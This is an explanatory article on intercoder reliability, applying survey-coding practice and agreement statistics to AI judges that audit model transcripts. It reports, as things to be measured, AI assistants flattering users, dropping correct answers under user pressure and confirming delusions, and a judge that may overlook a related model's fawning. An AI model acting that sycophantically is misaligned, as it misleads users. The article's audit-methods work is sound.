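# Intercoder reliability as a test for AI classifiers: from coding survey answers to auditing model outputs

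## Why is an AI classifier of model outputs like a survey coder?

A coder is a person or program that assigns texts to categories using a codebook, which lists the categories and the written rules for applying them. Intercoder reliability is the degree to which coders working independently give the same labels to the same texts. Survey researchers need coders when people answer a question in their own words, because someone has to decide that one answer is about jobs and another about privacy before anyone can report a percentage. If two careful coders would decide differently, the percentage is unreliable.

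AI developers and auditors now face a similar task. They want to know, for example, how often a model flatters its users or drops a correct answer when the user gets annoyed, but they have far more transcripts than people can read. So they use a language model or other classifier, called a judge, to label the outputs. The model that produced the outputs is called the audited model.

### One question and its codes

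In June 2025 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 US adults about AI. It asked 1,515 people who had just rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high for the main reason for their rating, without offering answer options (*American Trends Panel W173*, 2025).

Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) includes some of the replies, each beside the category it illustrates. A man in his thirties wrote that misinformation is "already a huge problem" and that AI can create it much faster than people can, an answer that illustrates damage to accurate information. A schoolteacher's fear that AI was taking over children's curiosity and problem-solving illustrates the erosion of human abilities and connections.

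The codebook behind these categories has five broad groups with narrower codes inside them, seven stand-alone reasons such as job loss, and four leftover codes for answers that are unclear, blank, "don't know" or about something else. The percentages come from counting the coded answers and weighting them to make the sample resemble the adult population. The erosion of human abilities came to 27%, inaccurate information to 18%, worries about human control of AI to 17%, and job loss to 9%. Unclear answers made up 4%, and 16% of people gave no answer.

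The full list of categories adds up to more than 100% because Pew allowed several codes per answer, according to a chart note in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Likewise, the five narrower codes in the largest group sum to 32%, while the group's total is 27%.

Counting the coded answers is easy, but choosing a code for each one takes judgment. Another man, in his forties, wrote about criminals using AI to fake people's likeness and voice. Pew uses his answer to illustrate the code for people using AI for bad purposes, which was applied to 11% of answers. But the codebook also has a code for difficulty in telling what is real, which mentions deepfakes and was also applied to 11%. An answer about criminals faking voices could reasonably go under either code, or both. A second coder who routinely chose differently would get different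 percentages from the same 1,515 people.

Coding survey answers unavoidably loses some of what people said. *How to Improve Coding for Open-Ended Survey Data*, a chapter that draws on material from the American National Election Studies, says researchers can often control this loss through their coding decisions, provided they write detailed codebooks and check that coders apply them accurately. Survey organisations have formal coding rules for this reason. Krippendorff, a leading theorist of content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), said more bluntly in *Coding Verbal Data*, a talk to survey researchers, that published statistics report what people said only after the analyst's categories have filtered, distorted and generalised it.

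### The same job with transcripts

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, could leave a user with a distorted picture of reality. It describes four levels of severity. At "none", the assistant gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings. At "mild", it lets a small factual error pass. At "moderate", it validates questionable beliefs or fails to challenge misperceptions. At "severe", it confirms a delusion, such as a user's belief in a government plot against them, or supplies fabricated information.

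The researchers then took 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small language model screened out conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, used the severity descriptions in its prompt to assign a level to each of the rest. It classified 0.076% of conversations as severe.

| Part | Survey question | Audit of a model |
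|---|---|---|
| Texts | Answers from 1,515 people | 1.5 million conversations |
| Codebook | Reasons for seeing high risks | Four severity levels, written into a prompt |
| Coder | Pew Research Center's coders | Claude Opus 4.5, after a screening model |
| Reported rate | 27% for the most common group of reasons | 0.076% for the severe level |

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a methods paper on labelling text with language models, treats the model as an instrument that applies the researcher's criteria. It gives the model the role of a trained coder with a codebook and holds it to the same measurement standards. The word "judge" is a little misleading because it suggests somebody with discretion.

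*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) is even closer to survey coding. Parikh sent 60 language models the same scripted messages, in which a user insists, for example, that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows more contemptuous each turn. Six language models then coded every transcript as HELD or FOLDED, according to whether the audited model kept its position. Under the codebook, one reply that gives up the position makes the whole transcript FOLDED, even if the model recovers later. Coding only the last reply could never produce a higher rate of folding from the same transcripts, and would probably produce a lower one. The rate therefore depends on the coding rule, just as the share of Americans who worry about deepfakes depends on which category the codebook assigns to faked voices.

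### Where the two jobs differ

The obvious difference is scale. Two people can each read 1,515 short answers and compare their codes for all of them. Reading 1.5 million conversations at one minute each would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Privacy can limit human checking further, since the people who run an assistant may not be allowed to read its users' chats. In practice, humans check a small sample and the judge classifies the rest. If the judge misclassifies one kind of conversation, it can repeat the mistake across the entire set, and there is no second reader to catch it.

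The behaviour is also often rare. The most common group of reasons in the Pew survey covers 27% of the 1,515 respondents, or roughly 400 people. A random sample of 1,515 conversations from the set that Sharma and colleagues studied would contain, on average, about one severe case. Such cases still add up, and Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. But when cases are this rare, even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count. If the true rate is exactly 0.076%, then 1.5 million conversations contain 1,140 real cases. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would add about 1,500 false ones.

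The third difference is that a judge may be closely related to the model it audits, while a survey coder is seldom related to the respondent. About 60% of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the judge was another Claude model. If the two models picked up similar habits in training, the judge may fail to flag replies that a human reader would find fawning. This possibility is worth testing, but it does not show that the 0.076% is wrong. Parikh, whose six coders came from three companies, ran such a test by recomputing the results with each company's coders left out in turn. The differences he had found between companies' models remained.

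### Two coders can agree and both be wrong

Besides intercoder reliability, there is intracoder reliability, the degree to which one coder gives the same labels when repeating the task. Krippendorff focuses on whether the coding instructions can be replicated. If a researcher sends the codebook to another agency, and that agency's coders reach the same results from the instructions alone, the coding is reliable. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that the coders must work independently. If two coders settle their labels together, their agreement is no evidence about the codebook. Researchers use several coefficients to measure agreement.

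Agreement between coders does not establish validity, which is whether the labels capture what they are meant to capture. In an invented example, a respondent answers the Pew question with "It'll do everyone's work for them and nobody will know how to do anything", and the codebook tells coders to use "job loss" for any answer that mentions work. Two coders working separately both choose "job loss". They agree completely, but both are wrong, because the respondent is worried about dependence on AI, which has its own code. If a hundred people write something similar, the coders can agree on every answer while overcounting job loss and undercounting dependence.

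Judges can fail in the same way. A prompt might define flattery as any reply in which the model tells the user they are right. Two judges using this prompt read a transcript in which the user rightly corrects a date and the model concedes, and both flag it. A third judge would most likely flag it too, and adding more would not help, because the definition is wrong.

Reliability is necessary because labels that coders cannot reproduce are not a stable measurement. But it does not show that the labels are correct, since coders can repeat the same error. In *Research Design issues in textual studies*, Benoit (2012) gives the extreme case of a coder who files every text under "Economic growth: positive" and is therefore perfectly reliable.

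Krippendorff's test for this kind of error in surveys is whether the codes match the way respondents would sort their own answers. A researcher can go back to some of the respondents and ask what they meant. That option is weaker for transcripts because, although an auditor can ask the audited model why it conceded the date, the reply is another text that somebody has to interpret.

He also remarks that a computer is perfectly reliable and that its coding may still make no sense to a reader. An AI judge's labels may also make no sense to a reader, but we can't assume the judge is perfectly reliable. A language model can label the same transcript differently on different runs, so its consistency needs measuring too.

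### Checking a judge against reference labels

To find out whether a judge is right, and not just consistent, an auditor needs reference labels to compare its labels with. A reference label is the label treated as correct when a coder is tested, and it usually comes from a consensus of several people or from an expert's decision. Medical researchers used to call the equivalent for screening tests a "gold standard". Trevethan (2017) explains in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* that many now prefer "reference standard", because the standard can itself be doubtful. That term suits transcripts too, because a human consensus about whether a reply was flattering is still a human judgment.

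Prevalence is the true share of texts that show the behaviour. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. A judge needs both high sensitivity and high specificity, because it could get perfect sensitivity by flagging everything or perfect specificity by flagging nothing.

In an invented example, an auditor has 10,000 transcripts from one model. In each transcript, the model says something correct and the user objects. The auditor wants to measure how often the model then takes its correct statement back. It does so in 500 transcripts, so the prevalence is 5%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Unlike in a real audit, every transcript has a correct reference label.

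The judge flags 400 (80%) of the 500 transcripts that show the behaviour and misses the other 100. Of the 9,500 that do not show it, the judge correctly leaves 9,025 (95%) unflagged and wrongly flags 475.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the transcript | 400 true positives | 475 false alarms | 875 |
| Judge does not flag it | 100 misses | 9,025 correct negatives | 9,125 |
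| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column of this table. In a real audit, before any human checking, the auditor sees only the right-hand totals, 875 flags in 10,000 transcripts (8.75%). *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* distinguishes the observed prevalence, the share of patients that an automated algorithm flags, from the true prevalence, the share who have the disease. In the invented audit, the observed prevalence is 8.75% and the true prevalence is 5%.

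Only about 46% of the judge's flags are right (400 out of 875), even though its sensitivity is 0.80. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts in which the model gives way that the judge flags, not the share of flags that are right. Trevethan illustrates the difference with animals: a dog is likely to have four legs, but that doesn't make an animal with four legs likely to be a dog. Most of the judge's flags are wrong because the model stood firm in nineteen times as many transcripts as it gave way in, so the judge had many more chances to flag a transcript wrongly.

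## What do survey researchers require before they trust coded answers?

In a real audit, people have to produce the reference labels by reading transcripts and applying a codebook, and they can do it badly. Survey researchers learned this from one of the most widely used surveys in political science.

The American National Election Studies (ANES) interviews Americans around national elections. It has always asked some questions that people answer in their own words, but for most of its history, researchers using its data saw only the codes assigned to those answers. They could read the original answers only by special request.

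### The Chief Justice and the Prime Minister

Some of these questions tested political knowledge. An interviewer named a public figure and asked what job that person held. One of the names was William Rehnquist, who led the US Supreme Court from 1986 to 2005.

The political scientist James Gibson described the coding rule for Rehnquist in a 2008 talk, summarised in ANES's *Conference on Optimal Coding of Open-Ended Survey Data*. Respondents got credit for calling him "Chief Justice of the Supreme Court", but not for saying he was a justice on the Supreme Court. The official title is actually Chief Justice of the United States. An article by Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, quoted in the blog post *Knowledge about the Supreme Court* (2009), adds that ANES once had interviewers judge the answers during the interview. Calling Rehnquist the "main guy" on the Supreme Court counted as wrong. By this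 standard, only 10.5% of people in the 2000 survey could identify him.

In 2004 the figure was about 31%, according to another blog post, *NES screws the pooch* (2008). Researchers who had only the codes couldn't tell whether people had learned more about Rehnquist in four years or the coders had become more lenient.

The same post reproduces the instruction for Tony Blair. Coders were to accept "Great Britain" or "England", but "United Kingdom is \*NOT\* acceptable (Blair is not the head of Ireland)". Blair was then Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, so two coders who followed this rule carefully would have agreed with each other and both marked the correct answer wrong.

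The choice of coding rule can change a survey's result substantially. In November 2004, Ipsos' *Supreme Court Study* (2004) asked people what job Rehnquist held and kept the different answers separate. 19% said Chief Justice of the Supreme Court, another 19% said Supreme Court justice, and 3% said judge. The share of Americans who knew who Rehnquist was is therefore 19% if only "Chief Justice" counts, 38% if "Supreme Court justice" also counts, and 41% if "judge" counts too.

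Gibson and Caldeira's own surveys found far more knowledge of the court than ANES had, but they used closed questions, in which people choose from a list. People can recognise or guess an answer they couldn't have recalled, so coding doesn't explain the whole gap. The Ipsos figures are better evidence on coding because all three come from the same answers to the same question.

ANES investigated after Gibson and Caldeira raised the problem. In a March 2008 memo, quoted in *Screwing the Pooch (NES knowledge questions)* (2008), it admitted that its coding might give "misleadingly unflattering portraits" of what the public knew, and it apologised to the researchers who had relied on the data. DeBell (2013), in *Harder Than It Looks*, concluded that for two decades ANES had coded political knowledge with procedures that were neither reliable nor replicable, which put other researchers' conclusions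 from the data in doubt. One of his remedies was to give partly correct answers, such as "Supreme Court justice", their own codes, so that each researcher could decide whether to count them.

### What ANES found in its own records

According to ANES's *2008 Open Ended Coding Project*, one person usually did all of the earlier coding, and the instructions were often vague, undocumented or both. ANES had not reported reliability and may never have calculated it.

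When one person codes all the answers, there are no disagreements to show that the rules are unclear, and that coder's habits push all the answers in the same direction. Patrick Sturgis, a social statistician, pointed out at the 2008 conference that the usual calculations of a survey's precision allow for random coding errors but not for one coder's consistent preference for a certain code. The published margin of error is then too small.

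The codes also changed from one election to the next. ANES added new ones in each presidential year it checked (1996, 2000 and 2004) without recording why, and it redefined old ones. Of the codes in the 2000 list, 22 were defined differently in 1996 and 31 in 2004. One covered candidates' links to poor people, needy people and the unemployed in 1996, but in 2000 disabled people replaced the unemployed in the definition. An answer that praised a candidate for helping the unemployed would clearly fall under this code in 1996 but perhaps not in 2000. A researcher who plotted the code over time might report that voters had lost interest in poverty when only the definition had changed.

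The list had nearly 600 codes, but the 30 most common covered more than half of the answers in each year. For the questions about what people liked and disliked about the candidates, coders left more than 40% of the codes unused each time. They still had to know all the codes to be sure of choosing the right one.

### The 2008 procedure

For the 2008 survey, ANES set out to apply a stricter procedure, based largely on criteria that DeBell had identified.

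Researchers first have to explain why their categories measure what the question is supposed to measure. The categories also have to be mutually exclusive, so that no idea belongs in two of them, and exhaustive, so that every answer belongs somewhere. Pew's overlapping codes for the answer about faked voices show that this is harder than it sounds.

Next, researchers write specific rules and test them on some of the answers. If the coders agree well, full coding can go ahead. If they don't, someone has to read the disputed answers to find out why. Unclear rules need rewriting, and coders who aren't following the rules need retraining or replacing. The online appendix *Coding Design for Open-Ended Responses* describes a small trial of this kind. Two student coders practised repeatedly on answers from pilot studies until they agreed on 90% of them. The answers came in random order, and the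 coders didn't know which version of the experiment each person had taken part in, so they couldn't favour the result the researchers hoped for.

In the full coding, two or more people code every answer from a record of what the person said, without discussing the work with each other. Coders send any questions to one designated person, who replies to all the coders at the same time. If only one coder hears that "main guy on the Supreme Court" is good enough, the two coders are now applying different rules, and researchers can no longer learn much about the written rules from their disagreements.

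The coders find out where they disagreed only after everyone has finished. They then explain their reasons to each other and agree on a code that both think is accurate.

Finally, ANES's criteria call for publishing the reasoning behind the categories, the coding rules, the reliability of the independent coding and the answers themselves. For each of eight groups of questions from 2008, ANES posted the coded data, the list of codes and a report on the coding. The page for ANES's *2008 Time Series Study* also offers a spreadsheet of the answers, redacted to protect respondents. Anyone who thinks a rule is wrong, as the one about Blair was, can now recode the answers.

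### Checking one coder's work

Coding every answer twice is expensive, so Pew Research Center had only a sample coded again in a 2020 study of bogus respondents in online polls. A senior researcher first coded more than 360,000 open-ended answers, partly to identify gibberish, non sequiturs (answers unrelated to the question) and failures to answer. Five other researchers then independently coded less than a sixth of them.

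Pew's sample included all 6,940 respondents who had given at least one answer that the senior researcher had put in one of those three suspect categories. It also included 3,000 respondents whose answers had raised no suspicion, 500 chosen at random from each of the study's six survey samples. Together these 9,940 people had given 57,599 answers. Pew left out blank answers because a computer had coded them automatically and they required no judgment.

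The checkers also reviewed 3,000 unsuspicious respondents, which let them look for bogus answers that the senior researcher had missed. If they had reviewed only people already under suspicion, they would have found few of these, though they could still have found answers that the researcher had wrongly called bogus.

Pew divided the sample into four batches and gave each batch to two of the five checkers, so every answer had three independent codes, including the original. The checkers agreed with the senior researcher 94% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.85 overall, above the 0.8 that Pew describes as generally desirable.

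| Question (Pew's label) | Agreement with the primary coder | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GETDONE | 92% | 0.87 |
| COMPUTER | 93% | 0.84 |
| CITYVISIT | 95% | 0.81 |
| GREWUPCITY | 96% | 0.85 |
| RETIRE | 96% | 0.81 |
| FEELS | 96% | 0.77 |
| All questions | 94% | 0.85 |

The question with the lowest agreement has the highest alpha, and one of the questions with the highest agreement has the lowest alpha. This happens because alpha corrects for chance agreement, as the next section explains.

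About 70% of the people in the sample were chosen because of a suspect answer. The 94% agreement rate therefore comes from an unusually difficult set of answers, and agreement across all 360,000 was probably higher. To estimate that overall rate, Pew would have had to weight the two groups by their true sizes.

Pew calculated these figures before settling the disagreements. The team then reviewed the answers on which at least two checkers had disagreed with the senior researcher and chose a final code for each.

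Researchers need to measure agreement before the coders discuss their disagreements. Suppose two people label the same 200 transcripts from the invented audit and disagree about 12 of them, so their agreement is 94%. They then discuss the 12 and settle on a shared label for each. Reporting 100% agreement would be misleading, because any two people who keep talking until they agree will get that score, however good or bad the codebook is. The 94% is more useful because it indicates how often two people with only the written rules would reach the same label, and the other 9,800 transcripts will be labeled without a discussion of each one.

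Settling disagreements is still worthwhile because the final labels are probably better than either person's first attempt, and an auditor who needs reference labels should use them. But the auditor also has to keep the first attempts to calculate reliability.

### Agreement that comes from habit

Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug (2016) found in *Classifying Open-Ended Reports* that coders agreed less often on longer job descriptions, even though these gave them more text to work from. The study used 32,362 descriptions from the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey of employment, each coded independently by two people.

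The researchers then wrote 800 descriptions themselves, varying the length and the job terms. Extra words again reduced agreement when the terms were easy to classify, but increased it slightly when the terms were difficult. This is plausibly because coders need the detail when a job term is vague, but when the term is already clear, more detail only gives them more to disagree about.

Conrad and colleagues asked coders to explain their thinking while they classified 100 of the descriptions. The coders had informal rules of their own, based on superficial features of the text. The researchers conclude that such rules probably make coding more reliable but don't necessarily make it more valid.

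For example, suppose the coders in one office are used to coding the first job that a long description mentions. A respondent writes "nurse, but these days I mostly run the ward's budget and staffing". Two coders both choose "nurse", although "health services manager" may be the better code. They agree because of a habit that isn't in the codebook. Their agreement makes the codebook look more reliable than it is, since coders in another office could read the same rules and choose differently. In the Tony Blair example, the written rule was wrong and anybody could have found the mistake by reading it, but an unwritten rule comes to light only if someone watches the coders work or asks them to explain their choices.

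### What researchers report in practice

Many published studies fall well short of the ANES procedure. Between 2010 and 2024, seven American political science journals published 258 articles that mention human coders, and in 150 of these the researchers used coders to produce data for their own analysis. Of those 150 articles, 30% give no measure of reliability, 37% say too little about who the coders were, and 41% don't describe the procedure well enough for anyone to repeat it. Only 29% meet all three standards, even though the standards are lenient. An article meets the first, for example, if it mentions any reliability calculation. Articles from 2020 to 2024 meet 2.1 of the three standards on average, up from 1.7 for those from 2010 to 2014.

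Psychology articles also often report too little about their coding. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* examined 956 articles in four leading psychology journals and found that 21% used open-ended data coded by people. Only about a third of these gave enough detail for a reader to replicate the coding or judge its validity.

Poor reporting doesn't prove that the coding was poor, since some researchers surely check reliability and leave it out for lack of space. But readers of an article that says nothing about its coding can't tell whether the coding was reliable. Users of the ANES knowledge codes were in the same position, and those codes went into articles and books for years before anyone noticed the problems.

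Professional rules now require researchers to disclose some of this information. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, revised its code of ethics in June 2026. The revised code, in AAPOR's *Standards and Ethics* (2026), requires researchers who use human coders to analyse content to report how many coders they used, whether they calculated intercoder reliability and, if so, the result. They must also provide the coding scheme. If anyone asks how the coders were trained and supervised, researchers must provide the details, within 30 days if these aren't immediately available.

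The AAPOR code requires only disclosure about reliability. It sets no minimum, and a researcher who never calculated reliability can comply by saying so. AAPOR leaves best-practice recommendations to other documents.

AAPOR's code also covers coding by AI. Researchers must name the software or AI platform, give the parameters or decision rules, and explain at what point people validated the output. But only human coders are subject to the requirement to report a reliability estimate. For an AI coder, AAPOR asks for an account of the validation, which can be a link to the platform provider's documentation. A pollster could therefore have a language model code 1,500 answers and meet the disclosure rules without ever publishing how often the model agreed with a person. That seems backwards, because a provider's general tests can't establish how well the model applies this particular codebook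 to these answers.

### The same practices with a judge

AAPOR's code is for opinion research and doesn't bind people who audit AI models. An auditor could still apply most of the ANES procedure to the 10,000 transcripts from the invented audit without much trouble.

The auditor would first have to explain why it matters that a model takes back a correct statement, and what counts as taking it back. Before anyone starts labeling, the auditor should have a rule for whether a model retracts its statement when it answers a user's objection with "you may have a point". The auditor should also have a label for transcripts that fit neither category, such as one that breaks off before the model has replied.

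For the trial, people and the judge would both label a small batch using the draft rules. The auditor would then read the transcripts on which they differ. If the rules are ambiguous, the auditor would rewrite the prompt, and if the judge doesn't follow clear rules, the auditor may need another model. The final test needs a different batch, because the auditor will have adjusted the prompt to fit this one.

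Independence requires that the people choose their labels without seeing the judge's. Running the judge twice doesn't provide a second coder, because that measures only intracoder reliability. If the judge treats every apology as a retraction, it will probably do so both times. Tired human labellers might make the same mistake, and their agreement with the judge would then be misleadingly high. The auditor could guard against this by having them explain their choices aloud on some transcripts, as Conrad and colleagues did.

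ANES's rule about questions also applies to the judge, which is easy to forget. When a human labeller asks whether "you may have a point" is a retraction, the answer has to go to the other labellers and into the judge's prompt. Otherwise the human labellers work from instructions missing from the judge's prompt, and some of the judge's apparent errors will be the auditor's. After each such change to the prompt, the judge has to label the earlier transcripts again.

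Human coders can settle disagreements by discussion, but this works poorly with an AI judge. If the judge changes its label as soon as a person objects, it may be showing the same behavior the audit is meant to detect in the other model.

The auditor would publish the prompt, the exact version of the judge, the agreement measured before any discussion and, where privacy allows, redacted transcripts. Prompts and model versions change even more easily than the ANES codes did. Suppose the judge flags 8.75% of transcripts this year and 6% next year, when it uses a new prompt and a newer model. The audited model may have improved, or the new judge may be more lenient. The auditor can find out by running the new judge on this year's transcripts.

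## Which agreement statistic should be used, and what does each one measure?

In the invented audit, the judge's labels match the human labels on 9,425 of the 10,000 transcripts, which is 94% agreement. A program that never flagged anything would have higher agreement. The audited model took back its correct statement in only 500 transcripts, so the program would match the human labels on the other 9,500, or 95%.

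Statisticians have invented many coefficients to deal with this problem. Hayes and Krippendorff mention a comparison of 43 for unordered categories alone. Six well-known ones use the same counts and differ mainly in how much agreement they attribute to chance. We can compute them on the audit by treating the human labels as a second coder's.

### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the percentage of texts that two coders label the same way. It doesn't correct for agreement that would occur by chance. It can't use a text that only one coder labelled, and on a severity scale it treats a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" the same as one between "mild" and "moderate".

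Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* why agreement percentages from different studies aren't comparable. Coders with fewer categories agree more often by chance. Two people picking labels at random will agree half the time with two labels, but only a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is much more common than the others. If there are two labels and two coders each give the same label to 95% of texts, chosen at random, they will agree on 90.5% of all the texts, so a real pair with 90% agreement has done slightly worse than chance.

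### Cohen's kappa

Several coefficients correct for luck with the same formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the coders achieved. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and a negative value means agreement below that level.

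Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, defines chance agreement as the agreement two coders would reach if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. In the audit, the humans find a retraction in 5% of transcripts and the judge flags 8.75%. By chance, both would flag 0.05 × 0.0875, or 0.4% of transcripts, and both would leave 0.95 × 0.9125, or 86.7%, unflagged, so chance agreement is 87.1%. Observed agreement is 94.25%, so kappa is (0.9425 − 0.8713) ÷ (1 − 0.8713) = 0.55, which means the judge and the humans achieved 55% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

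Kappa in this form works for two coders and unordered categories, and both coders have to label every text.

### Scott's pi

Scott's pi, from 1955, has the same limits as kappa and differs only in its model of chance, in which coders guessing at random all use each label at the same rate. Pooling the coders' labels gives that rate. Here the average of 5% and 8.75% is 6.875%, so chance agreement is 0.06875² + 0.93125², or 87.2%, and pi is also 0.55.

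Kappa and pi differ when one coder is much more lenient than the other. Suppose two people label 200 transcripts. Both report a retraction in 100 of them, neither reports one in 40, and they disagree about the other 60. If each coder reports a retraction in 30 of the disputed transcripts, kappa and pi are both 0.34. If the same coder reports one in all 60, pi is still 0.34 but kappa rises to 0.40.

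Hayes and Krippendorff consider it a serious fault that systematic disagreement between coders can raise kappa, because such disagreement is evidence of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio find this less strange because, in their view, kappa estimates chance agreement between the two people who did the coding, while pi estimates it between any two coders.

Pi's version is the right one for testing a codebook, because the test is meant to show whether other people could use it. There is some case for kappa when testing a judge, because the same judge will label the rest of the transcripts. But a judge that is too lenient inflates the reported rate, and neither coefficient shows that leniency is the problem. The auditor can see it by comparing the judge's 8.75% with the humans' 5%.

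### Fleiss's kappa

Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's pi to three or more coders in 1971. He called the result kappa, and Artstein and Poesio blame the name for a lot of later confusion, since Fleiss's kappa uses Scott's model of chance, not Cohen's. An author who reports "kappa" for three coders should specify which version they used.

For several coders, Fleiss' kappa calculates observed agreement from the share of coder pairs that agree. Suppose three people label 200 transcripts from the audit. All three find a retraction in 8 transcripts, two do in 4, one does in 6, and none do in 182. Each of the 190 unanimous transcripts counts as one, and each of the 10 split transcripts counts as one third because only one of its three pairs of coders agrees. Observed agreement is 193.3 out of 200, or 96.7%.

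The three people used the retraction label 38 times out of 600, so chance agreement is 0.063² + 0.937², or about 88.1%, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.72. Fleiss's kappa requires unordered categories and the same number of labels for every text, though the labels don't have to come from the same people.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

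The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all the coders' labels would differ. The audit has 20,000 labels, of which 1,375 are retractions (500 from the humans and 875 from the judge), so two random labels would differ 12.8% of the time. The judge and the humans differed on 5.75% of transcripts, which is 45% of the rate expected by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.0575 ÷ 0.128 = 0.55.

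For two coders and unordered categories, alpha is nearly the same as pi. It adds a small-sample correction, which in an audit of this size changes only the fifth decimal place. Its main advantage is flexibility. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), it can handle any number of coders, any number of categories, ordered or numerical scales, and incomplete data.

Alpha handles missing labels by comparing whatever pairs of labels exist. If three people share the work and only two read each transcript, every transcript still has one pair. A transcript with a single label is excluded because it has no pair. Alpha therefore suited Pew's check of its senior researcher, in which five checkers each read only some of the answers.

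Alpha's formula also explains the odd result in that study, where the question with the lowest agreement had the highest alpha. Dividing the observed disagreement by 1 minus alpha gives the disagreement expected by chance. For GETDONE, with 92% agreement and an alpha of 0.87, it is about 0.08 ÷ 0.13, or 62%. For FEELS, with 96% and 0.77, it is only about 17%. Both figures are rough because Pew's percentages cover agreement with the senior researcher, while its alphas cover all the coders. The codes for GETDONE must have been well spread out, making chance agreement unlikely, while most answers to FEELS must have received the same code.

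### Gwet's AC1

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) objects that kappa and pi estimate chance agreement as if coders might be guessing on every text, when they presumably know the answer most of the time and guess only when unsure. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, corrects only for the agreement those guesses would produce.

Nobody can observe which labels were guesses, so Gwet estimates how common guesses were from how evenly the coders used the two labels. If m is the average share of texts that coders flag, his estimate of the share of texts involving a guess is 4m(1 − m). This is 0 when every text gets the same label and 1 when the labels split evenly. A guess between two labels agrees with the other coder half the time, so chance agreement is half the estimated share, or 2m(1 − m).

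In the audit, m is 6.875%, so the formula implies guessing on 25.6% of transcripts and chance agreement of 12.8%. AC1 is therefore (0.9425 − 0.128) ÷ (1 − 0.128) = 0.93. With two categories, AC1's chance agreement is always 1 minus pi's, so pi's is 87.2% here. Because of this difference, the same 9,425 matches produce 0.93 on AC1 and 0.55 on pi.

Gwet's paper also gives a version of AC1 for more coders and more categories, as long as all the coders label every text. AC1 treats near misses on an ordered scale as full disagreements. Gwet left partial credit to a companion coefficient, AC2.

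### The same judge at different prevalences

Now suppose the judge always catches 80% of retractions and correctly leaves 95% of the other transcripts unflagged, but we vary how common retractions are in the set.

| Prevalence | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | AC1 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 20% | 92.0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 80% |
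| 5% | 94.3% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 46% |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 14% |

As retractions get rarer, observed agreement rises but kappa falls sharply, even though the judge hasn't changed. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises faster than observed agreement. At 50% prevalence, chance agreement is 50%, so observed agreement can be much higher. At 1%, chance agreement is 93.4%, and the judge's observed agreement of 94.9% is only slightly higher.

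### The dispute over rare categories

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti published a paper on what they called the paradoxes of kappa. One is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high. Another is that kappa can rise when one coder is consistently more lenient, as in the example of the 200 transcripts. Many later works take up the problem, including *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*.

Gwet gives an extreme case of the first. Two raters classify 125 people as having or lacking a trait. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94, but pi is −0.03, which is worse than chance. Gwet considers the negative value absurd because the raters agree about nearly everybody. Xie (2013) also recommends AC1 over kappa, in a paper for a conference of US government statisticians.

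Another proposed remedy is the prevalence-adjusted kappa. With two categories, it assumes that guessing coders would use both labels equally often, so chance agreement is always 50% and the coefficient is twice the observed agreement, minus 1. For the audit, it is 0.885. Hayes and Krippendorff count at least five reinventions of the same idea, including one called Maxwell's RE. In a simulation, *Factors affecting intercoder reliability* found RE more robust to changes in prevalence and to biased coders than alpha, pi, kappa or AC1.

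Krippendorff rejects the complaint that these coefficients are too low when raw agreement is high. *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2013) quotes at length from his 2013 commentary, in which he discusses two doctors who give 1,000 people a test for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one case, but they pick different people. They agree on 998 people, yet kappa, pi and alpha are all about zero. Krippendorff thinks zero is correct and calls the test "totally unreliable indeed". The test is meant to find people with the disease, and the doctors did not agree on any.

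Gwet strongly objects to a kappa of about zero when two doctors agree on 998 of 1,000 patients. He argues that a measure of agreement has to be high in such a case, and that whether a test can detect a rare disease is a separate question that calls for different methods. He also considers the reverse example, in which nearly everybody has the disease and each doctor finds one healthy person, but not the same one. Kappa is still about zero, although the doctors agree that 998 patients have the disease.

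The reversal is weaker than Gwet thinks, because it is the same table with the labels swapped and the doctors still can't agree on who belongs in the smaller group. Krippendorff could repeat that such a test fails to distinguish the healthy from the sick.

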